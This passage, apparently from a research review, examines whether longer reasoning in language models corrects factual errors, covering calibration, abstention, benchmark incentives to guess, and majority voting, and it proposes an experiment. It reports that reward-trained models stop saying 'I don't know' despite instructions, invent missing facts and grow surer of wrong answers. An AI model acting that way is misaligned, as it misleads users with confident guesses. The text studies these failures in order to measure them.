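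Accuracy fell or barely changed, so better answers do not explain the improvement. The study also tested Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, which would be the best-controlled comparison. But the published results for Qwen3-32B with thinking on are identical to those of QwQ, a different model, on every measure and question set, which suggests a copying error.

Yoon and colleagues also interrupted the traces at regular intervals and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the traces went on, while their accuracy changed little. In one trace, the model gave the correct answer, the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes, throughout. Its confidence fell when Pericles came up as a candidate and rose again when he was ruled out.

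Reconsidering a fact may change a model's confidence without changing its answer. When researchers removed the alternatives and backtracking from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces, its expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly worse than with no trace, but its accuracy stayed at 73%. The backtracking may still have corrected some answers, because the edited traces kept the passages that supported the final answer, even when the model had reached that answer by backtracking.

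Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on five benchmarks. The models often reported confidence above 85% even when they were wrong.

One study varied the amount of thinking for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, increasing thinking from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% on average and lowered expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more. Calibration also worsened with more thinking on questions that the models got wrong at every level, because they became surer of their wrong answers, whereas a model that was detecting its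 errors should have become less sure.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models, while Mei and colleagues varied the effort of reasoning models. When Yoon and colleagues lengthened reasoning traces by appending "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve either. Calibration, like accuracy, may improve a lot with some reasoning but very little with more.

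Calibration also depends on how difficult the questions are. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B seldom stated less than 55% confidence. This did little harm to its calibration on TriviaQA, where it was right 73% of the time, but its ECE was more than four times as high on NonambigQA, where it was right 49% of the time. All the models in the 2026 study scored below 40% on SimpleQA. A model that never states less than 55% confidence and gets 30% of its answers right has an ECE of at least 0.25.

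In the 2025 study, confidence became more accurate over the course of a trace. This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 study, in which confidence on SimpleQA became less accurate with greater reasoning effort. The studies used different models and questions, so a direct test would have to interrupt the same model's traces on SimpleQA.

Mei and colleagues also tested a method they call introspection, in which a fresh session of the same model read the earlier trace and gave a new confidence but could not change the answer. When asked what year Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from the sculptor Richard Serra, one model answered 1961 with 75% confidence. The correct year was 1969. The fresh session's output described the answer as resting on "inexact biographical guesses" and lowered the confidence to 20%.

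Introspection improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. A neutral prompt slightly worsened average ECE across the models, while prompts that asked the models to find flaws improved it, especially on SimpleQA. This improvement could again come from general caution rather than from finding particular errors, because if a model is overconfident everywhere, lowering every confidence score by 20 points reduces its ECE. The harshest prompt raised ECE on StrategyQA, where the models were right more often, as one would expect if it lowered confidence indiscriminately.

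### Questions that have no answer

Any definite answer to some questions is a mistake. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on false premises or have no known answer. The main measure is the share of these questions on which a model abstains, and asking for the missing detail counts as abstaining.

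Reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24% in a comparison of R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B with the models they were trained from. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects reasoning models train on most. When a problem lacked necessary information, some models invented it and then solved the completed problem.

As the thinking budget of s1.1 grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but abstention stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another. R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed the same trend, while results for o1 were mixed. This counts against the idea that models fail to detect errors only because they have nothing to check their memories against, since a model can see that a weight is missing from a maths problem by rereading the question.

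When the grader, another language model, read the reasoning traces as well as the answers, it found more expressions of uncertainty than in the answers alone. But it also found more of them on questions that the model should have answered, particularly for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait". *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

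Reinforcement learning may train models to answer despite such uncertainty. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on competition mathematics. A right answer earned one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned none. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable maths problems. Afterwards it declined 8%, even though each prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if it did not know.

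The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the data replaced by unanswerable problems, and rewarded the model for declining them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now declined 85% of the unanswerable maths problems, and its new abstentions in maths were highly selective. Compared with ordinary training, its accuracy on answerable problems was unchanged on MATH-500, but fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems.

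The evidence on factual questions is weaker. On SelfAware, a set of unanswerable questions such as where all aliens are located, the same model's refusal rate rose from 9% to 99%. But all five of the study's answerable benchmarks were mathematical, so a model that declined every factual question would have done just as well. The rise therefore doesn't show that the model recognises the limits of its knowledge, which is how Song and colleagues interpret it.

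### Why guessing pays

The same incentive exists outside training. In its September 2025 paper on the causes of hallucination, OpenAI argued that most benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, while "I don't know" scores zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that OpenAI examined scored answers this way. Developers who choose between models by these scores will tend to choose the ones that guess.

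OpenAI proposed a penalty for wrong answers, with the rule stated in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a chosen threshold. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Answering pays when this is above zero. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, and the $pt$ terms cancel to leave

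$$p > t.$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the second penalty as 2.) With a threshold of $t=0$ there is no penalty, and the rule is ordinary accuracy.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models respond to such rules. They gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with four thresholds. The prompts offered partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors, which creates the same incentive. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose.

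The models did not adjust enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, every model scored below zero after conversion to penalties, so each would have done better by declining every question. At the 75% threshold, the 3-point penalty for a wrong answer cancels out three right answers. A negative score therefore means that the models were wrong on more than 25% of the questions they attempted, although answering was worthwhile only when they were more than 75% sure.

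### Comparing short and long thinking

Without a stated penalty for wrong answers, a comparison between short and long thinking doesn't separate a model's knowledge from its tendency to guess. In Zhao and colleagues' SimpleQA results, turning thinking on gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.8 percentage points more right answers and 19.0 more wrong ones. Thinking was clearly better on accuracy alone, but with 1 point deducted for each wrong answer, it would have lowered the score from −16.5 to −25.7.

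The two conditions score the same at a penalty of about 0.52 (9.8/19.0), where the gain from the extra right answers equals the loss from the extra wrong ones. This penalty corresponds to a threshold of 34%, which is also the share of the net extra answers that were right (9.8 out of 28.8). Thinking was therefore worthwhile only for users who would accept a guess with about a one-in-three chance of being right.

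Applying a penalty afterwards only partly solves the problem. The model was instructed to answer only when sure, but was given no confidence threshold. It might have declined more questions if the prompt had stated the penalty for an error. A fair comparison would state the same rule in the prompt at both reasoning lengths and repeat the test at several thresholds. If longer reasoning raised the score only at a threshold of zero, the gain would come from guesses. If it also raised the score at 75% or 90%, the model would be giving more reliable answers or getting better at withholding wrong ones.

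### Errors that become harder to detect

Developers can also try to catch hallucinations with separate detectors that estimate whether an answer is false. Some detectors use the model's internal activity or the probabilities it assigns to its words, others ask the model how certain it is, and others check whether its answers to the same question agree. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such methods work when models reason first.

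On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 67% to 88%. The model's probabilities also became much more concentrated on a single option, whether that option was right or wrong. The AUROC of these probabilities fell from 0.78 to 0.70, so they became less reliable for identifying wrong answers.

Some of this fall may occur because reasoning fixes the errors about which a model was unsure, leaving the confident ones, which were always hard to detect. But reasoning can also make an existing error harder to detect. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model gave a wrong answer both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, it attributed the answer to "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

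With reasoning, AUROC fell in 440 of 768 combinations of models, prompts, datasets and detectors, or 57%. About half would fall by chance if reasoning had no effect, so the overall harm was modest. The harm was greatest for methods in which the model judges its own answer. The three models in the detailed results had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. This may be one reason the findings differ from those of Yoon and colleagues, whose models had 32 billion parameters and gained more from reasoning as size increased.

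Methods that compare several answers were more robust, perhaps because a model's final answer depends on the trace before it. Once a trace has settled on 1857, the model will almost certainly repeat that date as its answer, so the probability $p(y \mid x, c)$ is high even if the date was a guess when the trace first mentioned it. The uncertainty then appears only as differences between traces, so detecting it requires sampling more than one. In the Matthau example, the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples for one detector and 1 of 20 for another.

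## One long trace against several independent attempts

A long thinking trace may contain several attempts at the same question. If a model writes 1847, then 1857, then 1847 again, and answers with the most common date, it may avoid a wrong answer without detecting an error. Asking the model three times and taking the most common answer could give the same benefit. Separate attempts cannot correct one another, so any improvement from them must come from sampling and choosing. Researchers therefore need to compare a long trace with several shorter ones that use the same total computation.

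### How majority voting works

Parallel sampling means drawing several independent attempts at a question and combining them, usually by majority vote. The most common final answer wins, even if it gets less than half the votes. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method for chains of thought in 2022 and called it self-consistency.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability $p$. With an odd number of votes $n$, the probability that the right answer wins is

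$$P_n = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

For $p = 0.6$ and five votes, the probability of a correct majority is $0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078$, or about 68%. It rises to 79% with 15 votes and 98% with 101, although each vote is still right only 60% of the time.

Voting can also make an error more likely. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.30, one wrong answer has 0.45, and the remaining 0.25 is spread over wrong answers that never repeat. The table shows which answer wins if ties are broken at random.

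| Attempts | Right answer | Common wrong answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| 5 | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| 25 | 19% | 81% | under 1% |
| 101 | 4% | 96% | under 1% |

A few votes help slightly because they eliminate the scattered answers, but with more votes the common error wins. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the accuracy of voting can never exceed the share of questions whose most common answer is right. In this example, the right answer appears at least once in five attempts 83% of the time but wins the vote only 33% of the time.

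*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that models sometimes repeat the same wrong answer in every sample, and that larger models do so at least as often as smaller ones. This can happen with popular misconceptions, because the mistake may appear more often than the truth in the training data. It can also happen with rare facts that are easy to confuse with better-known ones. For example, a model asked for the date of *The Professor* may give the date of *Jane Eyre* every time.

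If a model can only guess vaguely at a rare fact, its wrong answers may scatter instead, and the winning answer may have very few votes. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) tested small models with five attempts per question. In 80–90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes.

Average accuracy can hide these losses. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on 198 hard science questions from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its chance of being right on 56.6% of them. The losses are less common on easier tests. On MATH-500, *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that more votes tended to lower accuracy on 3–12% of problems, depending on the model, and to raise it on 28–49%.

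If a long trace worked like a vote among its own attempts, it would also change some wrong answers to right ones and some right answers to wrong ones. It could fix more answers than it spoiled, so a net gain in accuracy does not by itself show that the model detected its errors.

### Attempts that depend on one another

Within a single trace, the model can see its earlier attempts when it writes a new one, which should help if it can find its own mistakes. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing independent attempts with chains, in which the model saw one or more of its previous solutions before answering again. With equal numbers of solutions, the independent attempts did better on competition mathematics and on programming.

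The researchers considered three explanations for the gap. Voting could have given the independent attempts an advantage, but the gap remained when the researchers applied the same vote to the chains. Longer prompts could have hurt the chains, but adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy. The evidence best supported the third explanation, that the models explored too little once they had seen a solution. On a problem whose answer is 735, for example, Qwen3-14B gave 147 in both its seventh and eighth solutions, with almost the same wording.

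Asking the models to find problems in their solutions worked no better than the prompt "Please re-answer", and worse on mathematics. On programming problems, the chains of two of the three models caught up when the researchers supplied error messages from every test, including the hidden ones, but this is outside feedback rather than self-correction. The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged the chains, because models wrote much shorter thinking traces when they could see an earlier solution.

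Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, gave both methods the same token budget and found the opposite. Chains beat independent attempts in 43 of 45 comparisons. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-235B solved 76.7% of the problems on a 2025 mathematics exam with a chain of six attempts and 30.0% with a vote among six independent ones.

However, each attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens, so many of the independent attempts may have been cut off before reaching an answer. A chained attempt could continue where the previous one had stopped, so chaining might score higher by finishing the work rather than by correcting it. The same model's advantage from chaining was only 12 points on the GPQA science questions. Short factual questions seldom need so many tokens, so the advantage may not carry over to them.

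Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied how thinking changes the spread of wrong answers. He sampled eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, using five mathematics and multiple-choice benchmarks. If $n$ of the answers to a question are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers agree is

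$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For example, if three of four wrong answers are the same, $C$ is 6/12, or 0.5. Thinking raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The increase remained when Althoubi used only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode.

An internal vote would have this effect. In the earlier example with the common wrong answer, five votes would raise the probability that two wrong answers agree from 41% to 89%. But thinking could also have this effect by removing random slips and leaving errors that come from a shared misunderstanding, so the result does not show that traces work like votes. Either way, agreement between several reasoning attempts is weaker evidence of truth than it may seem.

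### Appending "Wait" compared with voting

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) directly compared one long trace with several shorter ones on three sets of mathematics problems, using three distilled R1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The study lengthened the traces by budget forcing with the word "Wait".

Accuracy rose and then fell as the traces got longer. On GSM8K, the smallest model scored 82.2% with its normal traces, which averaged 385 tokens. Its score rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. In one problem, someone buys a house for \$80,000, spends \$50,000 on repairs and increases its value by 150%. The model correctly calculated a profit of \$70,000 in its normal trace and again after 5,000 tokens, but after 12,000 tokens it answered −\$10,000.

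Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early gains are largely an illusion caused by more varied answers. In their simplified model, the answer is a number drawn from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_\pi^2$. The reward for an answer follows another bell curve, with variance $\sigma_r^2$. If the peaks of the two curves are a distance $d$ apart and $v = \sigma_\pi^2 + \sigma_r^2$, the expected reward is

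$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{e^{-d^2/(2v)}}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}.$$

If the model's typical answer is far from the best one, more variance helps at first because some answers land closer to the best one, but too much variance spreads the answers so widely that few land near it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the expected reward is highest when $\sigma_\pi^2 = d^2 - \sigma_r^2$. If $d = 3$ and $\sigma_r^2 = 1$, raising $\sigma_\pi^2$ from 1 to 8 increases the expected reward from 0.030 to 0.081, even though the typical answer is no closer to the best one. At $\sigma_\pi^2 = 99$, the expected reward falls to 0.038.

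This shows that a rise and fall can occur without any correction, but it is a doubtful explanation of the GSM8K result. If the typical answer is already close to the target, extra variance lowers the reward from the start. The smallest model was right 82.2% of the time before anyone appended "Wait", so random variation should have spoiled more answers than it fixed. Some of the five-point gain may therefore reflect real corrections. The variance model also gives partial credit for being close, whereas a wrong name or year on a factual question earns nothing.

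The researchers also measured the entropy of the smallest model's answers, which is zero when all the answers are the same and rises as they become more varied. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 with normal traces to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points, and then to 3.0 as accuracy fell below its starting level. They sampled these answers after a fixed trace, so entropy here measures the model's uncertainty at the end of that trace, not how much separate traces differed.

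Majority voting used the same number of tokens more effectively than lengthening a single trace. With a budget of 16,000 tokens on GSM8K, enough for about 40 normal traces, voting scored 10.1 points higher than one normal trace, while repeatedly appending "Wait" scored 11.8 points lower. The gap of about 22 points is strong evidence that forcing a trace to run longer wastes computation, at least for these models.

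The results from Ghosal and colleagues are weaker evidence about reasoning models in general. The three models are small and learned to reason from a larger model's traces, and they acknowledge that larger models might behave differently. A model that keeps thinking because it has found a difficulty may also use the extra tokens better than one that is forced to continue. GSM8K also suits voting because the models' most common answer is usually right, which is less likely on hard factual questions.

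### Voting on factual questions

Zhao and colleagues tested majority voting on SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric in an appendix to their study of 14 reasoning models. They drew up to 15 attempts per question from five models, running GPT-5 mini and o3-mini at low reasoning effort.

Voting improved accuracy very little. GPT-5 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained about one point on SimpleQA with five attempts and nothing after that, and o3-mini gained nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4 points on SimpleQA with 15 attempts.

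However, the hallucination rate fell for every model, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, about 5 for o3-mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The table shows how many of the errors that disappeared became right answers, and the rest became abstentions.

| Model | SimpleQA | FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 26.1% | 14.5% |
| o3-mini | 20.4% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.9% | 66.7% |
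| Qwen3-8B | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7.4% | 1.4% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the models choosing to abstain more often. But each attempt used the same settings, so individual attempts should have been no more likely to abstain than before. The vote itself can produce abstentions, because every "I don't know" counts towards the same answer while wrong guesses may all differ. Suppose a model abstains in 40% of its attempts and otherwise gives a wrong answer that it never repeats. A single attempt then produces a hallucination 60% of the time. With ties broken at random, a vote among five attempts produces one 29% of the time, and a vote among 15 less than 1% of the time.

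When R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reasoned for longer on SimpleQA questions, 11.2% of the errors that disappeared became right answers. The figure was 7.4% with voting across independent attempts, so self-correction may not be needed to explain most of the 11.2%.

The study did not give voting and longer thinking equal token budgets, but its figures allow a rough comparison for GPT-5 mini. High-effort traces on SimpleQA averaged 3,300 tokens, slightly more than the total for ten low-effort attempts at about 300 tokens each. Hallucination fell as the number of attempts grew but rose by more than 15 points at high effort. No one appears to have published a comparison on factual questions with exactly equal token budgets.

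### Apparent corrections between two runs

Many experiments sample one answer per question at each thinking length and count the answers that changed. Chance can make some of these changes look like corrections. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly with probability 0.1, answers wrongly with probability 0.5 and abstains with probability 0.4, however long it thinks. The table shows the expected results of two runs.

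| Short thinking | Long thinking: right | Long thinking: wrong | Long thinking: unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Unanswered | 4 | 20 | 16 |

Half of the 50 errors in the first run disappear in the second, but 25 new errors appear on other questions, and longer thinking has no effect. Five of the errors that disappear become right answers, so someone who looked only at those 25 questions might conclude that longer thinking had corrected five errors and prevented the other 20 through caution.

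The totals can also differ by chance. In this example, the number of wrong answers typically rises or falls by about 7 from one run to the next. Running the short condition twice would show how many answers to expect to change by chance alone. Drawing many answers per question is better, because it can show whether the model became more likely to answer a particular question correctly. A rise from 2 right answers in 20 to 15 in 20 would be hard to attribute to chance.

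### What a sampling control requires

A sampling control compares one long trace with a vote among several shorter ones. Both must use the same total number of tokens, so if the long traces average 4,000 tokens and the short ones 500, each vote should combine eight short traces. The token limit must also be high enough for every attempt to finish, or the comparison may repeat the possible problem with the 4,096-token limit.

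The researchers must state the voting rule before they see the results, including how to break ties, whether "Weghorst" and "Wout Weghorst" count as the same answer, and whether "I don't know" counts as a vote. Dropping abstentions would make the method answer more questions, while counting them could make it look more truthful only because it answered fewer. The rule also cannot use the correct answers, because that would give voting the same unfair help that inflated some early results on self-correction.

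The long trace and the short attempts should use the same nonzero temperature. At zero temperature, the short attempts would be almost identical, so voting would achieve little. If their temperature were higher than the long trace's, they might explore more possibilities but also make more random mistakes.

A single vote can be right or wrong by luck, so each question needs many samples. Wang and colleagues generated 256 answers to each question, then repeatedly drew random subsets of a given size and recorded how often the vote was right. This avoids generating new answers for every vote. The long-trace condition also needs repeated traces for each question.

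Recording where the two methods disagree is also useful. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts a rescue when another method replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, and a regression when it does the reverse. If long traces often rescued questions on which the vote reliably chose a common error, sampling answers and choosing among them would poorly explain the gain, though better recall could still explain it.

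Finally, the margin of error should reflect the number of questions, not just the number of answers. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If their correctness has a correlation of $\rho$, Bay and Yearick's formula gives the number of independent answers that $n$ samples are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, ten answers to one question are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of answers is worth more than two. Suppose a model answers 200 questions ten times each and gets half of the answers right. Treating all 2,000 answers as independent would give a 95% margin of error of about 2 points, but the real margin is about 5. Althoubi avoided this mistake by resampling whole questions. Here, researchers would draw 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between long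 traces and voting. They would repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval.

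## An experiment that could confirm or refute the claim

Longer thinking can change a final answer in five ways. The trace may contain more corrections, bring out more stored facts, give the model more computation, make it more or less willing to answer, or include more attempts at the question. Comparing short traces with long ones measures only their combined effect. To isolate self-correction, researchers would have to stop the model from correcting itself, leave everything else unchanged, and see how much of the improvement disappeared. Nobody appears to have done this for factual questions, but most of the necessary methods exist.

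### The quantity to measure

Call a sentence a check if it questions or tests an answer that the model has already given in its trace, such as "Wait, Brontë died in 1855." Let $W$ be the hallucination rate at a given thinking length, and $W^*$ the rate at the same length when the model cannot write checks. The difference $W^*-W$ is the share of wrong answers that checks prevent. The part of the benefit of longer thinking that comes from checks is then

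$$(W^*_{\text{long}} - W_{\text{long}}) - (W^*_{\text{normal}} - W_{\text{normal}}).$$

Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal thinking | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Normal thinking, no checks | 49 | 32 | 19 |
| Longer thinking | 54 | 24 | 22 |
| Longer thinking, no checks | 51 | 29 | 20 |

Longer thinking lowers the hallucination rate by 6 points. Without checks, it would lower the rate by only 3 (from 32 to 29), so checks account for the other 3. Some of those 3 points are abstentions, because a check can also lead the model to say "I don't know". Preventing checks reduces the number of right answers by 3 with longer thinking and by 1 with normal thinking, so corrections account for 2 of the 6 points. We call these 2 points the correction effect.

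The correction effect subtracts the right answers that checks make wrong from the wrong answers they correct, so random switching would add nothing to it on average.

### The model and the questions

Researchers need a model whose full reasoning trace they can read and edit, which excludes many commercial models. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), a study of visual puzzles, had only summaries of the reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. A summary may omit a correction, and researchers can't resample the model's reasoning from it. An open model with adjustable reasoning effort, such as gpt-oss-120b, would work, though the result might not apply to the strongest commercial models. The developers of those models could run the same experiment internally.

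Every condition uses the same questions and one-line answer format. The prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer, and the model may answer "I don't know". The questions should be new, because a model might have seen the answers to public benchmarks in training, and would then give them immediately and have few errors to correct.

There should be three sets of questions:

- Stored facts, which the model can supply when it sees the text that leads up to them.
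- Unstored facts, which it fails to supply even then, and which it almost never gives in 100 attempts at the question.
- Derivations, such as how many binary digits a given number has, where the model can check its answer by a second method.

The unstored facts serve mainly as a control, because the model has no stored answer to switch to. A large correction effect on these questions would suggest a fault in the experiment. Perhaps the model had stored the facts after all, or preventing checks damaged its traces in some other way.

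Theory suggests that correction should help more with derivations than with single facts. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) treats a trace as a series of attempts, with the model looking for its mistake after each one. If the model can find the first wrong step, it can rule out every solution that begins the same way. The number of attempts it needs then grows far more slowly with the length of the solution than if the attempts were independent. The model loses this advantage if it finds only later mistakes.

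For example, suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8. A complete attempt succeeds 11% of the time, so independent attempts take about 93 steps on average to produce a correct solution. A model that noticed and redid each wrong step immediately would need 12.5 steps on average. If the solution has a single step, as when a model recalls a date, both methods need 1.25 steps.

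The derivations should also vary in difficulty. Kang and colleagues found that models reflected more often on easy mathematics problems than on hard ones, so a set of only hard problems might produce few checks.

### Conditions and predictions

The experiment has seven conditions:

1. No thinking, with an empty trace.
2. Normal thinking, at the model's default effort.
3. Longer thinking, at high effort rather than through budget forcing, which would itself prompt checks.
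4. A filler trace as long as the longer trace.
5. Recalled facts only, with thinking off. The facts come from the part of the longer trace before the first check, so the list contains nothing that a check has corrected.
6. A vote among independent attempts that together use as many tokens as one longer trace.
7. Longer thinking without checks, using the resampling procedure described below. Normal thinking without checks provides the comparison.

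The next table shows the expected hallucination rate in each condition if one explanation accounted for the whole benefit of thinking. "High" means the same rate as with no thinking, "middle" the same as with normal thinking, and "low" the same as with longer thinking.

| Condition | Self-correction | Better recall | Extra computation | Abstention | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | High | High | High | High | High |
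| Normal thinking | Middle | Middle | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| Longer thinking | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Filler trace | High | High | Low | High | High |
| Recalled facts only | High | Low | High | High | High |
| Independent attempts | Middle | Middle | Middle | Middle | Low |
| Longer thinking, no checks | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Right answers as thinking gets longer | More | More | More | No more | More |

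All five explanations predict the same results for the first three conditions, so an experiment that varies only the amount of thinking cannot distinguish between them. Several explanations are probably each partly right, in which case many of the real results would fall between the predicted levels.

### Taking a correction out of a trace

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed the basic method in *Thought Anchors*. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. For every sentence in these traces, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model replaced it with a newly generated one. They then compared the final answers, using only the replacements that differed in meaning from the original.

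One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. In sentence 12 the model proposed a recheck, and in sentence 13 it began to convert the number to decimal. The chance of a right final answer had been falling, but it rose sharply at sentence 13. The conflict between 19 and 20 first appeared in the model's text about 30 sentences later, and the explanation of the mistake came only in sentence 66.

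This example shows where to cut. If researchers removed only the explanation in sentence 66, the answer would probably stay at 19, and they might conclude that the model had not corrected itself. They need to cut before the check begins. Bogdan and colleagues did not formally study error correction, but their method needs only a few additions:

1. Generate several traces per question at normal and high effort, and find the first answer the model settles on in each. "Could it be 1857?" is not enough, so interrupt the trace there and ask for a final answer several times. If most replies are 1857, count it as the model's answer.
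2. Find the next sentence that questions or tests this answer, and cut the trace just before it. If there is no such sentence, keep the trace unchanged in every comparison.
3. Put the check back and let the model continue freely, many times.
4. Return to the cut and have the model write a different sentence. If the new sentence is also a check, reject it and draw another. Apply the same rule to the rest of the trace, and repeat the whole step many times.
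5. Repeat step 3, but reject and redraw about as many ordinary sentences as step 4 rejected checks. Comparing this with step 3 shows how much harm redrawing does by itself.
6. Subtract the share of right answers in step 4 from the share in step 5. Do this for normal and longer thinking. The difference between the two results is the correction effect.

In step 4, the model may still change its answer, as long as it doesn't check the answer first. If the rule banned every change, a wrong first answer could never become right, so the experiment's design would make corrections look essential. Under the looser rule, a model that happens to recall 1847 a few sentences later can still give that date.

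Researchers must follow the same procedure whether the first answer is right or wrong. Some early self-correction studies had models check only their wrong answers, which hid cases where checking turns a right answer into a wrong one.

The experiment also needs to prevent later checks, because an idea often returns after researchers remove it. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. Otherwise, removing one step may show very little. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), changing a single step rarely affected whether the model could reach the right answer, which the researchers attribute to repetition within the trace.

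Banning words such as "wait" would be simpler but less reliable. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that models can still verify their work in other words. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) warns that suppressing such words can also disrupt reasoning and lower accuracy. Models seem to learn to write "wait" largely from training data. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 models whose reinforcement learning started from a base model that almost never used the word. Their accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 still almost never wrote "wait".

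The continuations with and without checks must start from the same point in the trace, because the chance of recovery depends heavily on that point. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cuts failed Qwen3-4B traces at ten points and samples 16 continuations from each. In the traces it shows, the model often succeeded from early cuts but rarely from late ones. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) likewise reports that new continuations from three-quarters of the way through a flawed trace typically repeat the same kind of mistake.

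The traces can also show whether the model checks wrong answers more often than right ones. Let the hit rate $h$ be the share of wrong first answers that it checks, and the false-alarm rate $f$ the share of right first answers that it checks. Kou and colleagues used a standard measure of detection for errors they had planted in arithmetic:

$$d' = z(h) - z(f),$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. If a model checks 60% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, $d'$ is 0.78. If longer thinking raises these rates to 80% and 55%, $d'$ is 0.72. The model then checks more of its wrong answers but has become no better at telling them from right ones.

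### How many questions the experiment needs

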